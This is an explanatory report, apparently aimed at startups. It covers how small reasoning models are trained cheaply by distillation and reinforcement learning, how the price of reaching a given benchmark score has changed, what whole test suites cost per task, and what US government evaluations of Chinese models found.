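| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Training raised s1's score on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, from 8 correct answers to 17. s1 beat o1-preview in mathematics but scored 14 percentage points lower on GPQA. DeepSeek's distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, still scored 16 percentage points higher than s1 on AIME.

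The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a thousand examples picked at random gave 36.7% on AIME, and a thousand picked only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, against 50.0% for the chosen thousand under the same conditions. That gap is one question out of 30, too small to be meaningful, and the larger run took 394 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as many as the smaller one.

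Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens used in pre-training already contained a great deal of reasoning, and that the thousand examples only activated an ability the base model had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the same case, and DeepSeek came to a similar view from its work on R1. If they are right, the results of such a cheap fine-tuning run are limited by the base model. The teacher model matters too. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the follow-up model, s1.1, was trained on reasoning written by R1 instead of Gemini. Muennighoff and colleagues judged 63.0% of R1's answers correct and describe s1.1 as the better model.

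### Small models since then

Later developers combined the two methods. In November 2025, *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) presented VibeThinker-1.5B, a model trained at the Chinese social media company Weibo. The researchers began with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, fine-tuned it on varied worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Their version of reinforcement learning gives most weight to questions that the model gets right about half the time, since these provide both successes and failures to compare. They reported that training took 3,900 GPU-hours and cost $7,800. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 4.3 to 74.4.

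Xu and colleagues list R1 at 70.0 on AIME 2025, so the result appeared to show a model beating one more than 400 times its size. DeepSeek reports 75% for R1, which would make the two about level. Outside mathematics, R1 was clearly ahead, by 10 points on LiveCodeBench and 25 on GPQA.

In June 2026, *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed the earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model with one of 3 billion parameters. The researchers used stronger models to write several solutions to each question, then trained the new model on them in two rounds. For the second round, they kept only questions that had long solutions and that the earlier model had failed at least six times out of eight. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, in that order.

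One training stage adjusted the reward for the length of the reasoning. Shorter correct attempts earned up to 0.2 more than the standard reward of 1, and longer ones earned correspondingly less. A model that reaches the answer in fewer tokens is cheaper to use. Finally, Xu and colleagues collected the model's own best solutions from the three subjects, trained a single model on them, and used more reinforcement learning to improve how well it follows instructions.

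The table compares VibeThinker-3B with other small models of the past year and a half, and with one large model, DeepSeek's V3.2. The memory column assumes compression to 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Google's Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 6 GB | 77.5 | 72.0 | 78.8 |
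| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | 90.2 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | not given | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 15 GB | 90.1 | 68.3 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |

VibeThinker-3B is small enough to run on a phone. Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-20b should fit on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3.8-27B on one with 24. The scores for Qwen3.8-27B come from the model card by Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B themselves and gathered the other scores from developers' reports and public leaderboards, so the test conditions may differ. LiveCodeBench v6, for example, has versions with 131 and 454 problems, and models usually score higher on the longer one.

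The newest entrant is Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November 2026 by Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. It has 26 billion parameters and runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026). Its design passes text through the same layers more than once. The company says this lets the model reason for longer, as quoted in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026). It also says the model beats Qwen3.8-27B at coding for about a sixth of the cost per task.

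### Whether a tiny model equals a large one

VibeThinker-3B nearly matches DeepSeek V3.2 in competition mathematics. It equaled V3.2 on AIME 2026 and scored 76.4 to V3.2's 78.3 on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems. Xu and colleagues also tested it on programming contests from April and May 2026, after most of the competing models had come out. It passed 123 of 128 first submissions, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. These were repeated attempts at only 32 problems, but new problems are a better test than old ones that may have leaked into training data.

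Leakage is a concern with the older exams. Xu and colleagues argue that the base model for VibeThinker-1.5B came out in September 2024, before AIME 2025 was held. That rules out leakage of AIME 2025 through the base model, but not through the worked examples they added later. They removed any examples that shared a run of ten words with a test question, which would miss reworded questions.

VibeThinker-3B trails larger models on other benchmarks. On OJBench, a harder set of programming problems, it scored 38.6, against 48.4 for V3.2 and 54.7 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On GPQA it was 12 points behind V3.2 and 17 behind Kimi K2.5. Xu and colleagues do not claim that it can replace large general-purpose models. They propose that reasoning compresses well into few parameters because the same methods apply to many problems, while each fact has to be stored separately.

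The developers' own table suggests that the split is less clear. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which has barely more parameters than VibeThinker-3B, scored six points higher on GPQA (76.2) but ten points lower on AIME 2026 (84.0). VibeThinker's weakness in science is therefore probably due in part to its training, which focused heavily on mathematics and code. GPQA is also partly a reasoning test, so it gives only a rough measure of what a model knows.

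DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with V3, which share a base model, gives better evidence of what reasoning training changes. R1 roughly doubled V3's score on AIME, from 39.2 to 79.8, and nearly doubled it on LiveCodeBench, from 36.2 to 65.9. The gains were smaller on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (24.9 to 30.1), and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software projects (42.0 to 49.2). DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they take so long to check.

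Other developers have since made small models much better at long tasks. In Qwen's own tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 on DeepSWE, a test of extended programming work, up from 13.3 for its predecessor of the same size. In Qwen's comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the small model scored higher at operating a computer through its screen (84.3 to 72.7) but lower on command-line work (73.0 to 78.2) and on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields (30.8 to 40.0). Qwen also reports a higher score on SWE-bench Pro, but it ran its own model on a corrected version of the test and took the Opus score from Anthropic, so that comparison is weak evidence.

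These results are strong evidence that small models can do long tasks, though still far from reliably. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult agent tasks, Qwen3.8-27B completed 20.4% on a single try, about twice its predecessor's rate. It also generates a lot of text to get its results. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model averaged 28.8 minutes per task in the firm's index and was particularly expensive for an open-weight model of its size.

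### Why copying goes wrong over long tasks

A student model that learns by copying a teacher is trained only on situations the teacher got into. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the student has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each one. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is about 37% (0.99^100). After a mistake, the student may be in a situation the teacher would never have reached, such as halfway through editing the wrong file. Its training examples don't show what to do there, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too, and each new mistake takes it further from those examples.

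The number of wrong steps depends on whether the student model can recover from a slip. A student that slips on 1% of steps and recovers immediately will get one step wrong on average in a 100-step task and two in a 200-step task. If it never recovers, every step after the first slip is wrong, and the averages are 37 and 114, so doubling the length of the task roughly triples the number of wrong steps. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes.

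Training a student on written reasoning helps because teachers such as R1 often correct their own mistakes partway through, and the student can learn to do the same. This works best when a mistake exists only in the text, since an agent that has deleted a customer's records or sent an email cannot undo it by reconsidering. The examples also mainly show how to recover from the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student will make different ones.

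Reinforcement learning addresses this problem more directly. The model trains on its own attempts, including their mistakes, and the attempts that recover earn the reward. But long tasks are difficult to learn this way. With the same 1% error rate per step and no ability to recover, a model would complete a 500-step task about once in 150 tries. In a group of 16 attempts, all would fail about 90% of the time, leaving no success to learn from. Developers can break the task into shorter parts and check each one, but this requires writing the checks.

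### What the small budgets leave out

The $14 for s1 covers only the final fine-tuning run, on a base model that Alibaba had already paid to pre-train. The cost of that pre-training is not public, but training Olmo 3.1, a model of the same size, took about 200,000 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning s1. The abstract of *Tiny Model, Big Logic* gives $7,800 as the total training cost of VibeThinker-1.5B, but the paper's cost table shows that this covers only post-training. The table also counts only post-training for R1, so its comparison of the two models is fair.

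Teacher models also cost money to build and use. If each of s1's 59,000 worked answers had been as long as R1's average of 8,793 tokens on competition problems, buying them at R1's launch price would have cost about $1,100, roughly eighty times the cost of renting hardware for the fine-tuning run. Muennighoff and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade answers and sort questions by subject. Xu and colleagues used strong teacher models for VibeThinker-3B, often several times per question, but give no cost for VibeThinker-3B.

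Like DeepSeek's figures, these totals also leave out experiments and salaries. A single engineer's pay for a month or two exceeds the whole $7,800.

The low figures are still useful to a startup that downloads its base model, since its computing bill would be close to the cost of fine-tuning. A company with a narrow task and a reliable way to check the answers, such as whether the figures on an invoice add up, has reason to try these methods, although the experiments tested only mathematics, science and code. It would also need a teacher model whose owner allows distillation, which DeepSeek does and some closed providers do not.

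The most capable small models are harder to reproduce. The model card for Qwen3.8-27B describes its design but not its training recipe or cost, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the larger model's training data and methods as undisclosed. A startup can use and adapt such a model but can't tell what it would take to make the next one, so it depends on companies that can afford pre-training to keep publishing their work. Alibaba matters most among these companies because s1, both VibeThinker models and four of DeepSeek's six distilled models started from its Qwen models.

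## How prices have moved for a given level of performance

Most startups buy tokens rather than train models, so the price of other companies' models matters more to them than the cost of training. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen several-fold a year since 2023, while the price of using the best model available has risen. Individual models seldom change price. Nearly all the fall comes from new models that do the same work for less, so a startup saves money only if it switches to them.

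### Measuring price at a fixed score

Prices per token are hard to compare across years because newer models are more capable and often write more. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running a whole test. They used the Internet Archive to recover the prices that the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they took the lowest price any seller offered and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on each of three tests: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI publishes the token counts.

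They then fitted an equation to each test:

log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. It stretches the scale near the top, where improvement is hardest. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. β₂ is the change in the natural logarithm of cost over a year at an unchanged score. On GPQA it was about −1.67, so the cost fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year (e^1.67).

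The main version of the calculation leaves out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared only about price and score would never choose it. The remaining models form the price-performance frontier. The table gives the factor by which the cost fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test | Frontier models | Open-weight frontier models | All models |
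|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price a year. The evidence is good for science questions and mathematics. For software repair, the test closest to the work startups sell, they had only 13 frontier observations, and the interval includes a price increase. Prices also fell much faster for higher-scoring models, dropping 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

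To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Competition between hosts keeps markups on these models small, so a falling price should mostly reflect a falling cost. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing the open-weight figures of 4.6 and 4.7 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 and 3.3, so they estimate that algorithms cut costs about threefold a year.

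"Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The estimate applies only to the best models. For all open-weight models on GPQA, the yearly fall was just 1.2-fold, less than the improvement in hardware alone. A startup that picked an open-weight model without comparing it with the best models would have seen little of the progress.

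### Why the best model costs more

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once.

Suppose the best model of one year scores 60% on a test, using 1,000 tokens per question at $10 per million tokens, so each answer costs 1 cent. A year later, a small model also scores 60% with 1,000 tokens per question, but at $1 per million, so an answer costs 0.1 cents. The new best model scores 75%. Its tokens cost $5 per million, but it uses 20,000 per question, so an answer costs 10 cents. The cost per answer has fallen tenfold for a score of 60% and risen tenfold for the best score, although tokens are cheaper in both cases.

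The range of 3 to 18 is rough, because only seven models set records on GPQA in the period and only five on each of the other tests. Even so, a startup that needs a fixed level of ability, such as enough to read invoices, can expect its bill to fall, while one whose customers always want the best available model can expect to pay more.

Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast scores improve on a fixed budget. On GPQA, progress along the frontier was about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant, which means that much of the apparent improvement came from spending more. Budget mattered less on the other two tests. In mathematics, models that cost $0.10 to run on the test matched the scores that $1.00 models had reached about three months earlier.

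### Why estimates differ so widely

The best-known earlier estimate, published by Epoch AI in 2025, is far higher. It found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Epoch took each record score on six tests, found the cheapest model that matched it at each later date, and fitted a trend to the prices. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% for $0.12. The trend line through the six models in that series gives a 40-fold fall per year, but the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold.

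Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. Epoch AI measured price per token and left out reasoning models, which use far more tokens. Its data started in the market's early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. It also used far fewer models for each trend, sometimes as few as four.

The number of models is probably the strongest of these reasons. For six of its trends, Epoch AI had checked the cost of running whole tests and found that it fell at a similar rate to token prices. The largest difference was between a 200-fold and a 400-fold fall per year. This doesn't settle the matter for reasoning models, which spread mostly after the data ended in February 2025. The explanation about the early years fits less well, because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. Epoch AI's method also starts each series at the model that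 set the record, which is usually expensive, so the later fall looks steep.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is much closer to that of Gundlach and colleagues. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that prices have fallen 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the calculation tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Their main example is OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

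That is a fall by a factor of about 80 a year, much faster than Roodman's average, and much of the difference comes from the choice of starting point. DeepSeek had released R1 eleven days before o3, and R1 scored 71.5% on the same test. If R1 wrote as much per question as it did on competition mathematics, each answer cost about 2 cents. Measured from R1, the price fell by a factor of about 13 a year, in line with the average.

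*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures prices across the whole market, not just for the cheapest models. It uses a method that statisticians developed for computers, whose quality also changes quickly. The paper combines 4,605 test scores into one measure of capability and compares it with 21,024 posted token prices to estimate monthly changes in the price of a fixed capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Individual models' prices fell by only 7% a year. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole improvement came from better models at similar prices.

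*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a faster fall of about 70% a year in OpenRouter data up to October 2026. It also attributes the fall to new models. Developers of closed models changed prices in fewer than 5% of the months studied.

| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token price for a score | to February 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
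| Roodman | Cheapest cost of reaching a score | since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test on frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token prices on OpenRouter, adjusted for quality | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.3 times (70%) |
| Zhu | Listed token prices across the market, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (40%) |

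The estimates in the first three rows apply to a buyer who always moves to the cheapest adequate model, while the last two describe more ordinary choices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into price tiers and found that economy models halve in price every 1.10 years and mid-tier models every 1.55 years. These rates are slow because they leave out how much the models in each tier improve.

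All of these estimates depend on test scores, which leaked questions can inflate. Zhu found signs consistent with leakage in six of the nine tests that could be checked. Excluding those six tests barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the estimated yearly price decline to about 29%, with an uncertainty interval that includes no decline.

### Open and closed models on the frontier

As of November 2025, the cheapest model for a low or moderate score on GPQA was usually open-weight, while the highest scores came from closed models. Conventional designs, which use every parameter for each token, were the cheapest option at the lowest scores. Their scores levelled off at around 60%, and above that the best-value open-weight models were mostly mixtures of experts. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the mixture-of-experts models are also newer, so their design may not be the whole reason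 they offer better value.

Competition from open-weight models may also have pushed down the price of closed ones. In mathematics, the price fell 11.7-fold a year across the whole frontier, compared with 4.7-fold among open-weight models. In the middle band of GPQA scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while that of open-weight models did not. Gundlach and colleagues think this hints that closed providers were cutting their margins. The confidence intervals for the two mathematics figures overlap, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

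In Zhu's monthly figures, half of the total fall in price came in two months, February and September 2025. R1 accounted for about a third of the February drop. The largest contributors in September were two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano (43%) and GPT-5 mini (21%). By then, a frontier provider was lowering the price of cheap capability more than any open-weight developer was.

Tabarrok concludes that open-weight models threaten the frontier providers less than they seem to, because those providers are also cutting prices at every level of performance. GPT-5.6 Luna, a very cheap closed model, supports this. For a startup, though, it doesn't matter much whether a cheap model is open or closed as long as several sellers compete. Openness matters more when the startup wants to keep using a model that its owner would like to retire.

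### Prices in late 2026

On 26 August 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that it launched at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Nolan put the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then widely considered the most advanced model on sale, at roughly $10 per million tokens.

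GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at one fortieth of the price, according to 钛媒体's *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.3-Flash*. Kimi K3 also scored 57 when it came out six weeks earlier, but its tokens cost 20 to 30 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash's. Zhipu ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 100,000 Chinese-made chips, according to 智东西's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026).

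GLM-5.3-Flash produced 150 million output tokens in the index's tests, compared with a median of 64 million for models in its price range, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Even so, the whole set of tests cost only $138 to run.

Competition between hosts is clearer for GLM-5.3-Flash than for R1, whose prices on OpenRouter showed no sign that rivals had undercut DeepSeek. In October 2026, *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 35 providers. Relace charged $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same output price as Zhipu. A customer who sends three tokens for each one received would have paid about 16 cents per million tokens at Relace, compared with 24 cents at Zhipu's launch price. OpenInference had the lowest input price, $0.032, but charged $1.20 for output, so the same customer would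 have paid 32 cents. Some hosts, including OpenInference, also run the model compressed to 4 bits, which may change its answers. The larger GLM-5.3 cost much more everywhere, with output starting at $1.32 (*GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), compared with $0.20 for Flash.

Other prices have gone up. 李 reports that MiniMax doubled all its prices in 2026, and that Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at more than three times what its predecessor cost. Zhipu raised its prices three times in the same year it launched Flash. In September it added a version of Flash that is up to five times as fast at 2.5 times the price, according to 第一财经's *智谱发布GLM-5.3-FlashX 扩算力、提速度、提定价* (2026). DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

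These rises fit Zhu's finding that the quality-adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu's data stop before GLM-5.3-Flash and V4.1-Flash came out, so the price may already be falling again. Chinese developers now sell models at very different prices, as American companies do, so a startup can no longer assume that a Chinese open-weight model is cheap.

Demand has held up so far. By the end of August, Zhipu's customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year. Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua University, whom 李 interviewed, cautions that this doesn't prove Zhipu can set its own prices. Wang thinks the test will come when computing power is less scarce, competition is stronger, and customers have to decide whether to renew at the higher price.

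### Whether low prices will last

A price list doesn't show what serving a model costs, so it can't show whether the seller is losing money to win customers. Company accounts are better evidence. DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report in The Information that Nolan cites. DeepSeek had not yet raised its prices, so even at the lower prices it was not selling tokens below the cost of serving them. The margin is close to the theoretical 85% that DeepSeek calculated for one day in 2025.

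DeepSeek still made an overall net loss of 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million, so it spent about 2.5 yuan for every yuan it took in. Its prices cover the cost of running its current models but not its other costs, including developing new models. Investors are paying the difference, and DeepSeek was seeking another $7.4 billion from them in August.

Prices for open-weight models already released seem unlikely to rise unless accelerator rents do, because other hosts can keep selling access to them whatever the developer charges. It is much less certain that the next good model will be as cheap, or open-weight at all, because that depends on developers whose sales do not yet cover their research costs.

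List prices also leave out promotions, such as the temporary half-price offer and free storage of cached input that Zhipu launched Flash with. Large customers negotiate unpublished discounts, so the average price that enterprises pay may differ from any of the trends above. Price lists also don't show how many tokens a model needs to finish a job. Zhu couldn't establish whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen, because the only token counts available dated from the summer of 2026.

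Prices from hosts that did not develop a model help show whether the developer is subsidizing its own price. These hosts have no research to promote and no later model to sell, so when several of them match or undercut the developer's price, that price is probably not far below cost. But hosts also raise money from investors and may spend it on low prices to attract customers.

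## Outside tests of cost per task, quality and security

In July 2026, Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3's output tokens as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol's, then OpenAI's best model. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its full test suite on both, K3 cost only 29% less. Some open-weight models finish tasks for a tenth of what a closed rival costs, but buyers can't identify them from token prices alone.

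### What the whole suite cost

The table combines bills that Taboga collected with Intelligence Index scores and costs per task from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Score | Input / output price per million tokens | Whole suite | Average per task | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 60 | $10 / $50 | $5,631 | $2.75 | 73 |
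| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 59 | $5 / $30 | $3,443 | $1.04 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 57 | $3 / $15 | $2,437 | $0.94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 56 | $5 / $25 | $3,753 | $1.80 | 58 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | 54 | $2 / $6 | $640 | $0.31 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 51 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | $0.32 | 177 |

K3's bill was high because it wrote about 130 million output tokens over the suite, against a median of about 63 million for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens made up roughly $1,950 of the $2,437 bill. The median number of tokens would have cost about $945 at the same price.

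A model with a lower token price can cost more to run. Zhipu charged almost 30% less per token for GLM-5.2 than SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, charged for Grok 4.5, but GLM-5.2 cost 11% more to run through the suite and scored three points lower. It was more than three times as fast, though.

K3 was only 10% cheaper than Sol in average cost per task, a smaller saving than in total cost. Artificial Analysis averages the cost per task within each test, then weights the tests by their share of the index, so a test with a few long jobs can count as much as one with hundreds of short questions. The smaller saving suggests that K3 saved less on the long jobs.

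AA-Briefcase, a separate test of long jobs, supports this. It gives models realistic business projects that end in a spreadsheet, a presentation or a memo. K3 took 56.4 minutes per project, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It wrote 120,000 tokens in that time, or about 35 a second. That is close to its normal speed, so it spent nearly all of the time writing.

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, had written 42,000 tokens per project. Yet on the index, K3 wrote fewer tokens than K2.6, 132 million compared with 166 million (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A startup can't assume that the model that writes fewer tokens on one kind of work will also write fewer on another.

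Output is also only part of the bill for a long job. K3's 120,000 output tokens cost $1.80 per project, but it took 83 turns and had to read the conversation so far on each one. If the conversation grew steadily to 120,000 tokens, K3 read about 60,000 on an average turn, or 5 million in all. This reading would cost about $1.50 with Moonshot's 90% discount on cached input, and $15 without it.

K3 scored higher but did not give fewer false answers. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. K3 scored 18 and K2.6 scored 6, so K3 was wrong on about 28% of questions and K2.6 on about 27%. The hallucination rate rose because K3 declined to answer only about 26% of questions, compared with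 40% for K2.6.

### Cheaper models and newer ones

The cheapest model with a middling score changed twice in July 2026. At the start of the month it was GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the index at $0.32 per task. By the middle of the month two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ($0.21) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ($0.26), had matched that score for less. On 31 July DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash that scored 50 at roughly $0.028 per task, according to a chart that Willison reproduced. That is less than a seventh of Luna's cost. In this case low token prices ($0.14 for input and $0.27 for output) did lead to a low cost per task, at least until DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

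Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder. It dropped GPQA Diamond and added AA-Briefcase and other long tasks, so July and November scores are not comparable. K3, which scored 57 in July, scores 44 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 57 on the new index. It used 54 million output tokens, fewer than the median of 65 million for similarly priced models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it still cost $6.24 per task because OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. By then, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, OpenAI had cut Sol's prices to $4 and $20, so Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's.

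A customer can also set how much effort Astra puts into its reasoning. At the lowest setting it scored 43, about the same as K3, and took 3.1 minutes per task instead of 19.2. It cost $1.42 per task at that setting, according to the Korean edition of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The top setting costs 4.4 times as much and scores 14 points higher. The choice of setting can therefore affect the bill as much as the choice of model.

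In November, OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Together they took second place on the index and, according to Artificial Analysis, made up most of the frontier of performance against price per task. A buyer looking for the best value in mid-November would therefore probably have chosen a closed model at most quality levels above the cheapest.

### The American government's tests

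The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published its first test of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. Across 13 tests, a small American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

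CAISI had an interest in the outcome. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as evidence that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI could have tilted the comparison through its choice of tests, rival models and headline results.

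CAISI's later findings suggest that it did not simply produce the answer its minister wanted. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and found it cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had chosen the tests before seeing the results. To choose the American model, it excluded any that did much worse on public tests or cost much more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

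On the seven benchmarks, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. Token prices make this spread plausible. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), about a fifth as much for cached input and somewhat less for output. These prices favour V4-Pro for jobs that keep returning to the same text and GPT-5.4 mini for jobs that read a lot of new text once.

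CAISI combined nine benchmarks in five fields into one rating, with a method from school testing called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The software then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

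The table gives some of the underlying scores, in per cent. The GLM-5.2 column comes from a test that CAISI ran two months later.

| Test | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 74 | 75 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 44 | 42 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | not tested | no result | 63 | 79 |
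| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 100 |

The open-weight models are close to the best on the public tests of science, mathematics and software repair. They are far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and V4-Pro is far behind on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are mostly private too. A simple explanation is that the older public tests have become too easy to separate a good model from a very good one. Another is that Chinese developers trained on material resembling the public tests, but that would not explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same pattern of scores as V4-Pro.

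CAISI's disagreement with the developers depends mostly on the private tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro matched models about two months old, but on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Keeping tasks private prevents leaks into training data, but it also means outsiders can't check the tasks for bias.

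### Security

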